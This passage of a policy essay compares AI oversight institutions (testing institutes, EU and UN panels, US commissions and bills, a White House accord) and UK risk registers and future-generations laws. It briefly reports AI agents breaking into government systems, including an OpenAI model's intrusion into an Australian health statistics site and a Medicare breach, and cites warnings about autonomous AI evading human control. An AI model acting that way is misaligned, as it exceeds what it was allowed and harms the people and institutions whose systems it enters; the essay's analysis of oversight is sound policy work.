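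AP compares AI testing with car safety. US government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set standards. They don't need the manufacturer's cooperation because they can buy the cars. An AI institute can test a model without the developer's cooperation only if the developer has published the model in full. The US centre's best-known report was on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. Jay Obernolte called it a "strong report" in a statement published by the House Science Committee Republicans. The centre did not need DeepSeek's permission, and criticising a Chinese company was unlikely to upset anyone in Washington. The report shows that the centre can do good technical work, but it is weak evidence that the centre would be as frank about an American company that could cut off the centre's access to its models.

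Testers also need access to the full log of what an AI agent did, which the developer usually has. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told AP that testers of a flight-booking agent might once have checked only whether it booked the correct flight. That check would have missed a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

The US centre also shows that a government can silence its own testers. The reported order to stop publishing did not come from a company, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Some people who spoke to AP thought that moving closer to the White House might bring the centre more influence and funding. But the White House could also withhold findings that embarrassed it, and Congress would have trouble knowing what was missing.

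### Whether to give the institutes a legal basis

A law could make an institute permanent, require it to publish, give it a right to test models without companies' consent, or do any combination of these. A Senate bill would establish the US centre in law but leave most of its work voluntary, according to an unofficial summary, congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would also require audits by the Government Accountability Office. Obernolte planned to establish the centre in law through his own bill, the Great American AI Act.

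Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it wouldn't guarantee any money. The Office of Technology Assessment still exists in law but has had no budget since 1996. A duty to publish, with exceptions for security, would probably have helped CAISSI more in 2026 than permanent status, because senators could at least have pointed to a breach of the law.

The case for a right of access is strongest for models that companies have not released. In a September 2026 letter to senators, ARI (2026) and other groups complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits of AI models and of how companies develop them.

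British ministers have so far resisted giving AISI powers. One minister, asked about this in July 2025, replied that existing regulators should supervise most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Another minister gave much the same answer in the Lords that October. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025) records an MP's regret that the government would introduce no AI bill that session and his or her call for a "strengthened statutory remit" for AISI.

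Regulating at the point of use is sensible for a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's lending model. It would have done little about the OpenAI model that broke into an Australian government health statistics website, because OpenAI had not released the model and it had no users at the time.

A better objection is that companies may become less open with an institute that can punish them. Engineers who now describe a worrying result over the phone might start sending it through lawyers. Legislators could reduce this problem by having AISI test models and a separate regulator decide whether to act. A minister told the UK Parliament in evidence that AISI already shares some of what it knows with Ofcom, the communications regulator. But companies would soon learn that what they told AISI could reach the regulator, so the separation would only partly keep them open.

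Several company leaders now say they want binding rules, which makes a breakdown in cooperation less likely. A breakdown is still possible, because a company can support regulation in general but fight the first order it receives.

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, creates a scientific panel of outside experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act also gives the panel a defined way to start an official inquiry. The Commission chooses up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms from applicants with relevant expertise. Members must be independent of AI developers.

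The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect one of two things. A model may pose a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or it may meet the criteria for the Act's stricter rules on models with systemic risk, which could cause large-scale harm. An alert can then set off the following steps:

1. The panel explains its reasons and the relevant facts, and identifies a contact at the developer.
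2. The Commission informs the AI Board, where the member states sit.
3. The Commission may demand documents and information from the developer.
4. If the documents are not enough, it may test the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
5. It may then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs for its work.

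These provisions allow the Commission to act on an alert but do not require it to, even if the alert is well argued. It may be reluctant to order an American company to withdraw a popular product during a trade dispute. But an alert leaves a written record, and national governments on the AI Board could ask why the Commission had not acted. AISI's warnings, by contrast, trigger no legal procedure.

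The panel has had little time to show results. The Commission invited applications to join it in the summer of 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2026. Before then, the panel could have alerted the Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission could not have imposed a fine or ordered a recall in response.

### The UN's scientific panel

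The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications and proposes a list, which the Assembly approves. No more than two members can come from the same country or employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

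The panel's members summarise existing research and have no right to see a company's models or records. Their main product is an annual report, which under the founding resolution should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Assembly scheduled the first report for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. It also excluded military uses of AI from the panel's remit.

Any government or company can ignore the report. The panel is most useful to countries that cannot afford their own institute and would otherwise rely on American or Chinese companies for their facts. It will do much less to change policy in Washington. In September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

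### The National Security Commission on AI

A temporary commission disbands after its deadline, so it relies on others to carry out its recommendations. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in its annual defence act in August 2018. Senior members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 members, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired the commission, and other members came from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

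Those members understood the technology and worked for companies that stood to gain from more government spending on it. The commission also tried to work largely in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. In 2020 a federal court ruled that the commission had to follow the law on open meetings.

The commission published its final report in March 2021. Congress often changed its recommendations or enacted only parts of them, so it is hard to count how many became law. Of six prominent recommendations, four had become law in some form by the end of 2022.

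| Recommendation | What Congress did by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|
| Put the Pentagon's AI centre directly under its top leadership | Enacted, with the centre reporting to the deputy secretary |
| Set up a steering committee on new technology for defence and intelligence leaders | Authorised |
| Build a shared national computing resource for AI researchers | Created a task force to plan it |
| Support chip manufacturing in the United States | Enacted in the CHIPS and Science Act |
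| Raise spending on AI research outside defence to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Not funded |
| Create a White House technology council under the vice president | Not created |

The report also contained many smaller proposals, so its overall adoption rate may differ from four in six. A worldwide chip shortage and heavy lobbying by manufacturers also helped to pass the chip subsidies, so the commission doesn't deserve all the credit for the four adopted proposals. The Senate roadmap of May 2024 repeated the $32 billion target, but Congress still did not fund it.

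The first three measures in the table became law before the commission published its final report. It sent Congress recommendations in batches, with draft legal text, and Congress put some of them in the defence act for 2021. Trump vetoed that act for unrelated reasons, but both chambers overrode the veto because they considered the act too important to lose. A standalone AI bill would probably not have survived.

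The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which focused on cybersecurity, had even more success with the same act. About 25 of its recommendations became law through it, including one that created a national cyber director. Four of the commissioners were sitting members of Congress, so they were well placed to get proposals they had helped write into the bill.

### Baird's proposal and the problem of delay

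Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary who is now at the Center for American Progress, wants Congress to create an AI commission with six months to make its first report. Its members would include leaders of the committees on technology, commerce and national security, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. Baird would have them answer four questions:

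- What should the federal government do about AI, and what abilities does it lack?
- What are developers and the businesses that use their models responsible for, and how should the government enforce those duties?
- How should companies, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

She cites three earlier efforts. A commission after the Cold War advised intelligence agencies to turn towards threats such as terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Markle Foundation, which Baird then led, convened a private task force in April 2002. Within six months the task force had a plan for agencies to share more information. The official 9/11 Commission adopted its ideas over the next 20 months, and they became law.

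These precedents are less encouraging than Baird suggests. The post-Cold War commission was right about the danger in its 1996 report, but five years later the agencies were still sharing too little information to stop the 9/11 attacks. The Markle example shows mainly that a private group could start sooner than Congress. The 9/11 Commission was a success, and Congress passed a law within five months of its July 2004 report, but nearly 3,000 deaths had already persuaded Congress that something had to change.

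Critics usually object that commissions let politicians put off a decision while appearing to act. Whether this is true depends on what Congress would have done otherwise. In 2018 few members had a major AI bill ready to pass, so the National Security Commission probably delayed very little. As of December 2026 there are several bills, and a leader who wanted to avoid a vote on any of them could say that Congress should wait for the experts.

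Baird anticipates some of this. She wants Congress to require independent reviewers inside AI companies, along with government safety reviews, without waiting for the commission. But her timetable has already slipped. She wrote in October and hoped that Congress would be ready to act by spring. A commission created in early January 2027 would report in July at the earliest, even if it found its members and staff on the first day. At Anthropic's estimated doubling time of four months, the length of task that AI can complete would nearly triple over those six months:

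6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 doublings, and 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8.

A commission would therefore make sense for questions that can wait, such as which agency should supervise AI in the long run. Congress does not need six months of study to decide that companies should report when their AI agents break into government computers.

### A safety board or a Department of AI

Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim want a permanent body with more power than a testing institute. They have backed a bill for an AI safety board within the Commerce Department, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. The board could use the department's technical staff already at CAISSI. It could also inherit CAISSI's problems, since Commerce exists largely to promote American business and its secretary answers to the President. To be more independent than CAISSI, the board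 would need members the President could not easily dismiss and its own right to demand records and publish its findings.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced bills in September 2026 that go much further. The bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban superintelligence, defined as AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced model and get its approval before releasing one. A new scientific board would advise the department, which would make the decisions.

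The bills would also pause advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the department could adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or release new ones. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

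The EU also uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk, but it lets their developers continue working once they meet extra duties, while the American pause would stop them entirely. Unless the bill makes an exception, it might prevent a company from retraining an existing model to remove a dangerous flaw.

The condition for ending the pause is also risky, because Congress could pass the bill and then fail to fund the department's staff. An agency without money usually does nothing, and here that would leave the ban in place until Congress provided the money. The pause might then last much longer than some members intended when they voted for it, though supporters of a permanent ban may not mind.

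Casar argues that no other industry is allowed to set its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for government approval of dangerous products, but a weaker one for a pause of uncertain length. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for tougher rules, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said a "more measured approach is necessary". The bills have almost no chance of surviving a veto while Trump is president. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

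### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it.

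The accord had a clear advantage over the bills in Congress because it took effect at once. Outside auditors may find problems that a company's own staff missed or preferred not to raise. But AP reported that the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what role government testing would have if companies chose their own evaluators.

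In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, joined it. The White House has said that the force will keep the United States ahead in AI, and that Trump has separately asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

Clayton has the President's attention and access to secret intelligence, which CAISSI's acting director probably lacks. He can help agencies share what they know about foreign models and AI-assisted attacks. But intelligence agencies usually keep their findings private and have little experience regulating American companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.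 The President can also change the force's task or close it at any time.

Anthropic signed the accord but wants more than it provides. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train the next one. Anthropic had just delayed training a new model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unlike that delay, a legal waiting period would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

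## Risk registers, chief risk officers and duties to future generations

A testing institute or a commission can warn ministers about a danger, but somebody in government still has to prepare for it. Many governments keep a national risk assessment that lists possible emergencies, scores each one and assigns it to a department. In the UK, reformers have proposed a chief risk officer to check how well departments prepare. Other campaigners want a law requiring every public body to consider people not yet born.

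### How the UK assesses its risks

The UK government has a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes an open version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out on 14 July. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) explains the method in more detail:

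1. Officials ask experts in government, universities and industry which events could do substantial harm at a national level. They want a representative range of emergencies, since a complete list would be impossible.
2. A department or agency becomes the owner of each risk and has to assess it.
3. The owner writes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of the event once highly unlikely variations have gone.
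4. The owner estimates how likely that scenario is to happen at least once. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for attacks, because attackers' plans change faster.
5. The owner scores the harm from 1 to 5 across seven areas, including deaths and injuries, essential services and the economy.
6. Panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge the assessment, and officials plot the scores on a grid.

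The third step is meant to make the scores comparable, because without a common standard one department might submit its best case and another its worst. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published internal guidance under which owners should submit a "challenging yet plausible" scenario, supported by evidence such as intelligence reports or historical precedent.

Likelihood also has five scores. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and the boundaries between the higher scores are 1%, 5% and 25%. Officials estimate the chance of an attack from the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability.

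One entry added in 2026 is a sophisticated cyber attack on a data centre. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives its likelihood as 5–25% and its impact as moderate, with up to 200 deaths. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has the same likelihood score but a catastrophic impact. The cyber attack's likelihood covers two years and the pandemic's covers five, so the annual likelihood is roughly 2.5–13% for the attack and 1–6% for the pandemic.

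A department that owns a risk in the register is mainly responsible for assessing it. Ownership doesn't come with money to prepare for the risk, or make clear to the public which official to blame if the department fails to prepare.

### How an extreme risk can drop off the list

An invented example shows why the period matters. Suppose that a laboratory-made pathogen has a 0.1% chance each year of escaping and killing two million people in the UK. A certain kind of flood has a 5% chance each year of killing 100. Officials leave out anything with less than a 1% chance of happening in the period they assess. (This cut-off is invented too, and the real register includes some risks below 0.2%.)

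If the annual chance is *p*, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Period | Pathogen | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.2%, left out | 9.8%, listed |
| 5 years | 0.5%, left out | 22.6%, listed |
| 25 years | 2.5%, listed | 72.3%, listed |

Yet the pathogen is much the worse danger on average:

pathogen: 0.001 × 2,000,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year

flood: 0.05 × 100 = 5 expected deaths a year

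With either of the periods the UK uses, officials in this example would plan for the flood and ignore a risk 400 times as deadly.

The worst-case rule can cause a similar problem with risks that stay on the list. Suppose 97 of every 100 pandemics kill 100,000 people each and the other three kill five million each. A risk owner who dismissed those three as highly unlikely variations would leave 15 million of the 24.7 million expected deaths, about 61%, out of the plan.

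The grid also blurs differences between the most extreme risks. Its top impact score covers everything above 1,000 deaths, so an accident that killed 1,100 people would score the same as a pandemic that killed five million. Its lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2%, whether the chance is one in 600 or one in a million.

The UK method has a reasonable defence. Nobody can measure a 0.1% annual chance of something that has never happened, and a department that wanted more money could simply claim a higher figure. The register is also mainly for emergency response planners, who build general capabilities, such as stockpiles and expert teams, that help with many disasters whether or not anyone listed the cause. But prevention depends on somebody having thought about the particular cause. Spare hospital beds, for example, do nothing to stop a pathogen escaping.

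The Centre for Long-Term Resilience responded to the 2023 register by asking the government to assess long-term risks, including extreme ones, over 15 to 25 years. This would have put the invented pathogen back on the list. It would also have required officials to estimate dangers from technologies that do not exist yet, and those estimates would have been much less reliable than the ones for floods.

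### The chief risk officer

The same think tank proposed a bigger change in *Future Proof* (2021), a report on how the UK could prepare for extreme risks. It borrowed the "three lines of defence" model from large companies. Under this model, one group manages a risk, a second checks that the first is doing so properly, and a third reviews the whole system from outside.

In government, the first line would be eight new units in departments, each answerable for particular extreme risks. The second would be a chief risk officer with a central office, who would set standards for the units, challenge their plans and report to Parliament. The third would be an independent national institute for extreme risks.

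A unit in the health department might be responsible for the risk from the invented pathogen and write the plan. The chief risk officer could ask why the unit assumed a vaccine would be ready within six months, and the institute could check whether both had underestimated the danger. At present, the department that would pay for preparation also writes the assessment, so it has some reason to choose a milder scenario.

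The proposal's weakness is that the officer would have few ways to make a department spend money. The Treasury would still decide budgets, and ministers could choose not to act on a critical report. Several layers of checking could also make departments less careful, if each layer relied on another to catch its mistakes. The plan would therefore depend on the units having real authority in their departments, which a new central post cannot give them.

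### The Lords committee and what followed

The House of Lords committee on risk planning, which the APPG for Future Generations helped create, published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. It recommended appointing a government chief risk officer to lead a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience. The committee also wanted officials to look further ahead, publish more of what they knew and examine the country's weak points as well as the likelihood of each event.

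Ministers replied in March 2022 and accepted many of the suggestions, but they did not create the new office. Instead, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, got a Head of Resilience. In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, the government also promised a yearly statement to Parliament and a separate process for long-term risks, and it has since introduced both.

By December 2025, weeatquince found the clearest progress in how the government identified risks. The public register was more detailed, relied less on single worst cases and covered five years rather than two for some risks. The longer period partly revived an old practice, since the UK government's *National risk register of civil emergencies* already used five years in 2015.

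Accountability improved less. The Head of Resilience did not oversee risk management across government. The Conservative government had promised in 2023 to invite outside experts to challenge the classified assessment, and weeatquince saw no evidence that this had happened. But Pat McFadden, then the minister responsible, wrote in the foreword to the 2025 register that his government had brought in external experts to challenge it. Because the assessment is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the experts changed anything important.

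In July 2024 the Covid-19 inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office replace individual departments in leading preparation for the largest emergencies, and that an independent statutory body advise on that preparation. That month the Prime Minister set up a single ministerial committee on resilience. A UK government update (2025) describes the Cabinet Office and the lead departments refreshing the arrangements for each catastrophic risk. Departments therefore kept ownership of the risks, but ministers had one committee in which to discuss them.

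### AI in British risk documents

The UK government separates *acute* risks, sudden events that need an emergency response, from *chronic* risks, which do their damage gradually. It treats AI as a chronic risk. The 2023 register included AI systems in a list of chronic risks but did not assess any of the risks on that list. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* called this a shame, given how serious those risks were.

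The first assessment, the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, came two years later, on 8 July 2025. It covers 26 risks, including one on the "use and capability" of AI. It does not give them probabilities, because officials thought the usual scoring worked badly for lasting problems that affect one another. Officials used workshops and scenarios to explore how each risk might develop. The measures listed against each risk are examples and may not be government policy. McFadden promised only one more edition before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

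AI appears in the 2026 register mainly as something that makes other risks worse. Risk owners now have to show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the emergencies they assess. Several of the new entries concern cyber attacks, which the government says AI can automate and make easier to carry out. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links the additions to the rapid spread of AI. None of the announced additions describes an AI system acting outside its operators' control.

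Such an incident would be hard to fit into the method. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, a chronic risk would have caused an acute emergency. The incident might also count as neither an attack nor an accident. Nobody intended the Medicare breach, so officials could not have estimated its likelihood from an attacker's intent, and there was no long record of similar accidents to count.

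Other parts of government have been less hesitant. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned in October 2025 of possible future risks from autonomous AI that might evade human control. The science department had set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to coordinate work on AI risks. The government also commissioned RAND, a US research organisation, to study loss of control. In July 2025 RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on how to recognise a loss-of-control incident, and that developers prepare ways to contain one.

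The planning became more urgent after the breaches of 2026. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said an attack on the UK like the one on Medicare was "likely, if not inevitable" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). He announced preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous systems (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). In November, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI attacks on critical infrastructure were likely by 2028 (Boston 25 News, *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*).

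Narayan's plans included looking at how serious AI incidents and near misses should be reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the plans had no timetable and created no new power, and that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services. The Medicare breach supports her second point, because if only victims had a duty to report, there would have been no report until OpenAI sent its email.

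### The American catastrophic risk law

Congress tried to lengthen the government's time horizon in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence act. Republican Rob Portman and Democrat Gary Peters had sponsored the bill in the Senate. It required the Department of Homeland Security to assess risks that could seriously set back human civilisation or cause human extinction. The assessment had to include expert estimates for the next 30 years and list even very unlikely threats.

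RAND carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline. It covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. It concluded that overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. Geological records give some idea of how often large asteroids strike and supervolcanoes erupt, but there is no similar record for advanced AI.

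The law requires the department to repeat the assessment only every ten years. This is fine for asteroids but far too slow for AI, whose abilities changed a great deal in the two years after RAND published its assessment. Portman and Peters had wanted a committee of agencies to work on these risks, but the final version left it out. The law requires the Federal Emergency Management Agency to write a strategy for keeping people alive after a catastrophe and test it in an exercise, but it doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for prevention.

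### The Welsh Act and its commissioner

Wales took a broader approach with the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies, from the Welsh Government to local councils and health boards, to pursue sustainable development. Each body sets its own objectives in support of seven national goals, such as a healthier and a more prosperous Wales, and must take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. Public bodies must also think long term, prevent problems and involve the people affected.

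A body covered by the Act can refuse a recommendation from the Future Generations Commissioner if it is satisfied that it has a good reason, or it can deal with the subject in another way, but it must publish its response. Jones and colleagues overstate this duty when they write that the 44 bodies originally covered had to follow the recommendations. The commissioner can give advice, do research and review how a body is applying the Act, but cannot overturn a decision or impose a fine.

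The best-known test of the commissioner's influence was a planned motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued that the road was incompatible with the Act, although the Welsh Government had told a public inquiry that it complied. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road because of its cost and the harm it would do to the environment. Howe probably made that decision easier, but he might well have made it without her.

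Courts have been reluctant to settle such arguments. In 2019 campaigners used the Act to challenge Neath Port Talbot council's decision to close a school. The High Court refused to let the case proceed, and the judge described the duty as "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". A refusal at that stage does not bind later courts, but it gives objectors little reason to pay for another case.

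Auditors have found more effect than the courts. The Auditor General for Wales examines public bodies under the Act and reports every five years. The 2020 report found that bodies were applying the Act but needed to do it better. The 2025 report concluded that the Act was making a difference to how they worked but had not produced the system-wide change its supporters intended. This is a modest result after ten years, but auditors would probably have had less to examine if the Welsh Government had only issued guidance.

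### Lord Bird's bill

Lord Bird, a peer who founded the magazine *The Big Issue*, wanted a stronger version for the whole UK. He introduced the *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* in Parliament in 2021, but it did not become law.

| Clauses | What the bill would have done |
|---|---|
| 2–5 | Defined the aim as meeting present needs without stopping future generations from meeting theirs, and set national goals after a public consultation |
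| 6–10 | Made each public body set objectives and meet them |
| 11 | Required bodies to assess effects at least 25 years ahead when changing policy, tax or spending, or explain why they had not, with an exception for defence and national security |
| 12–15 | Required national indicators and yearly progress reports |
| 16 | Made the government report after each election on risks over at least 25 years, including unlikely but severe ones, with each department's plans for them |
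| 17 | Made bodies report and justify their spending on prevention |
| 18–20 | Had auditors report every five years, and the budget watchdog assess long-term risks, including total economic collapse |
| 21–23 | Created a joint committee of six MPs and six peers to examine bills and propose amendments |
| 24–31 | Created a commission that could demand information, investigate bodies and take them to court |
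| 32–33 | Let people sue public bodies, and let courts fine them |
| 37–40 | Set up a citizens' panel of at least 50 people and gave a minister in each department the job of promoting the aim |

The bill differed from the Welsh law mainly in enforcement. A public body could still have refused a recommendation for a good reason, as in Wales, but anyone could have sued it for missing its own objectives. This might have encouraged bodies to choose easy objectives. The bill tried to prevent that by requiring objectives to "maximise" a body's contribution to the national goals, but a judge would have had trouble deciding whether a council could have contributed more to national wellbeing.

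Clause 16 would have extended the period for assessing risks to 25 years, kept unlikely disasters on the list of risks, and made each department publish a plan, leaving out anything that had to stay secret for national security. These measures were similar to what the campaign for a chief risk officer proposed. The clause had little to do with wellbeing objectives and would have been useful by itself.

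### Scotland and Israel

The Scottish Government promised a commissioner for future generations in 2021 and consulted the public in 2023. According to weeatquince, respondents supported a duty on public bodies to think about the long term but were divided over the commissioner. The government then proposed adding wellbeing "now and in the future" to its National Performance Framework, the statement of aims that guides its policies. Public bodies would have no legal duty to follow the framework.

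Sarah Boyack, a Labour member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own bill to create a duty to future generations and a commissioner for them. In December 2025 weeatquince thought the bill was unlikely to pass before the 2026 election. The Scottish Parliament had paused the creation of new commissioners in 2024 while it reviewed how many it was paying for. The proposal also had to compete with others for commissioners to represent groups that, unlike future generations, could lobby for themselves.

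In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations covering 12 policy areas. The commissioner could comment on bills, initiate others and, in practice, block legislation that harmed future generations. The notes to the law mentioned possible harm from genetic engineering and other new technologies. When the first commissioner's five-year term ended, the Knesset did not appoint another. The official reason was money, but Jones and colleagues report that members also felt the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work.

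### General duties and named owners

Critics of these laws think "the needs of future generations" is too vague to guide a decision. A new housing estate gives young people somewhere to live but may destroy a wetland their grandchildren would have valued. Supporters and opponents of a project can both claim to speak for the future, as they did over the Newport motorway. Future people cannot complain that a commissioner has misunderstood them, so a commissioner can easily come to favour the causes popular among the people who write in.

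Vague duties also produce paperwork. Under clause 11 of Lord Bird's bill, even a small spending change would have needed an assessment or a published reason for not writing one. Officials under time pressure would probably have reused standard paragraphs, and the few decisions that matter most for later generations might then have received the same attention as minor ones.

There is also some evidence that these institutions neglect extreme risks. Jones and colleagues looked at the Welsh commissioner soon after the office opened and found no sign that it was considering global catastrophes. This is partly because Wales lacks power over many of the relevant subjects. A body responsible for health, culture, jobs and the environment can also always find something more immediate to work on.

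Supporters reply that a duty can change habits without a court case. An official who wants to raise a problem thirty years away can point to the law, and auditors will later ask what the department did. A law is also harder to remove than an administrative body. The UK's Sustainable Development Commission had no basis in statute, and ministers abolished it easily after 2010. Jones and colleagues think this helped persuade Welsh politicians to legislate. The supporters' best argument is that a general duty applies to dangers nobody has listed yet. In 2015, for example, hardly anyone in government would have thought to name an owner for the risk of rogue AI agents.

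A duty can also be much more precise than the Welsh one. The Climate Change Act 2008 makes the UK government set legal limits on emissions for five years at a time and explain how it will meet them. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans did not comply. Judges could rule on the plans because the Act set numbers and named the minister responsible. Nobody can set a similar limit for the chance of an engineered pandemic, but a law could require a plan, an exercise every few years and a published list of what went wrong.

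Naming an owner for a risk doesn't guarantee that the country will be prepared for it either. Pandemic flu had been near the top of the UK's register for years, and the health department was responsible for it, yet the Covid-19 inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Before 2023, the register's worst-case pandemic was an illness like influenza, and officials assumed that the plan would work for other airborne diseases. The department needed someone with the authority to question that assumption, and this need is the strongest reason for having a chief risk officer.

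When a government already knows about a danger, a named owner with specific tasks and an outside critic will probably achieve more than a general duty. A general duty is more useful for finding risks that have no owner. The UK already knows about the danger of losing control of AI, and the science department's risk function coordinates work on it. But coordinating that work does not make the risk function answerable for it, and the same department is responsible for helping the British AI industry grow.

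## Why reforms stall: incentives, follow-through and money

A government can know about a danger, make someone responsible for it and still fail to prepare. Voters may not reward spending on preparation. Politicians who would lose power to a new body have good reason to block it, and the groups that might campaign for it often struggle to pay their staff.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential election results with federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties between 1988 and 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and planning for earthquakes. They checked whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings,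 so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results.

Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, which gained about 0.77 percentage points in a county when relief there rose from $1 to $10 per person. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The government also spent far more on relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million on preparedness.

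The neglected spending was apparently the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% rise in preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced disaster damage in the next term by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a term, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two terms:

damage avoided: 0.00105 × $47.0 billion ≈ $49.4 million

extra spending: 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million

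return: $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 for each dollar

Adding the damage avoided in later terms, with an allowance for interest and wear, raised the figure to about $15. The estimate is imprecise, since statistical error alone means the return in a single term could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the best project it turned down would probably have returned less.

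People seem to reward help that they personally receive, which is discouraging for anyone who wants politicians to fund an AI testing institute. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, while money to clear debris from a whole town made no difference. Short-sightedness does not explain all the results, because voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term.

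Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters do not want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% preferred the reverse. Respondents also rated an imaginary governor seeking re-election, who in some versions had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention raised the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A second survey in 2023, when fewer people were thinking about Covid-19, again found a strong preference for prevention.

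People can support prevention in a survey without voting for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness before voters at general elections. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. One more defeat would have put the approval rate slightly below that average.

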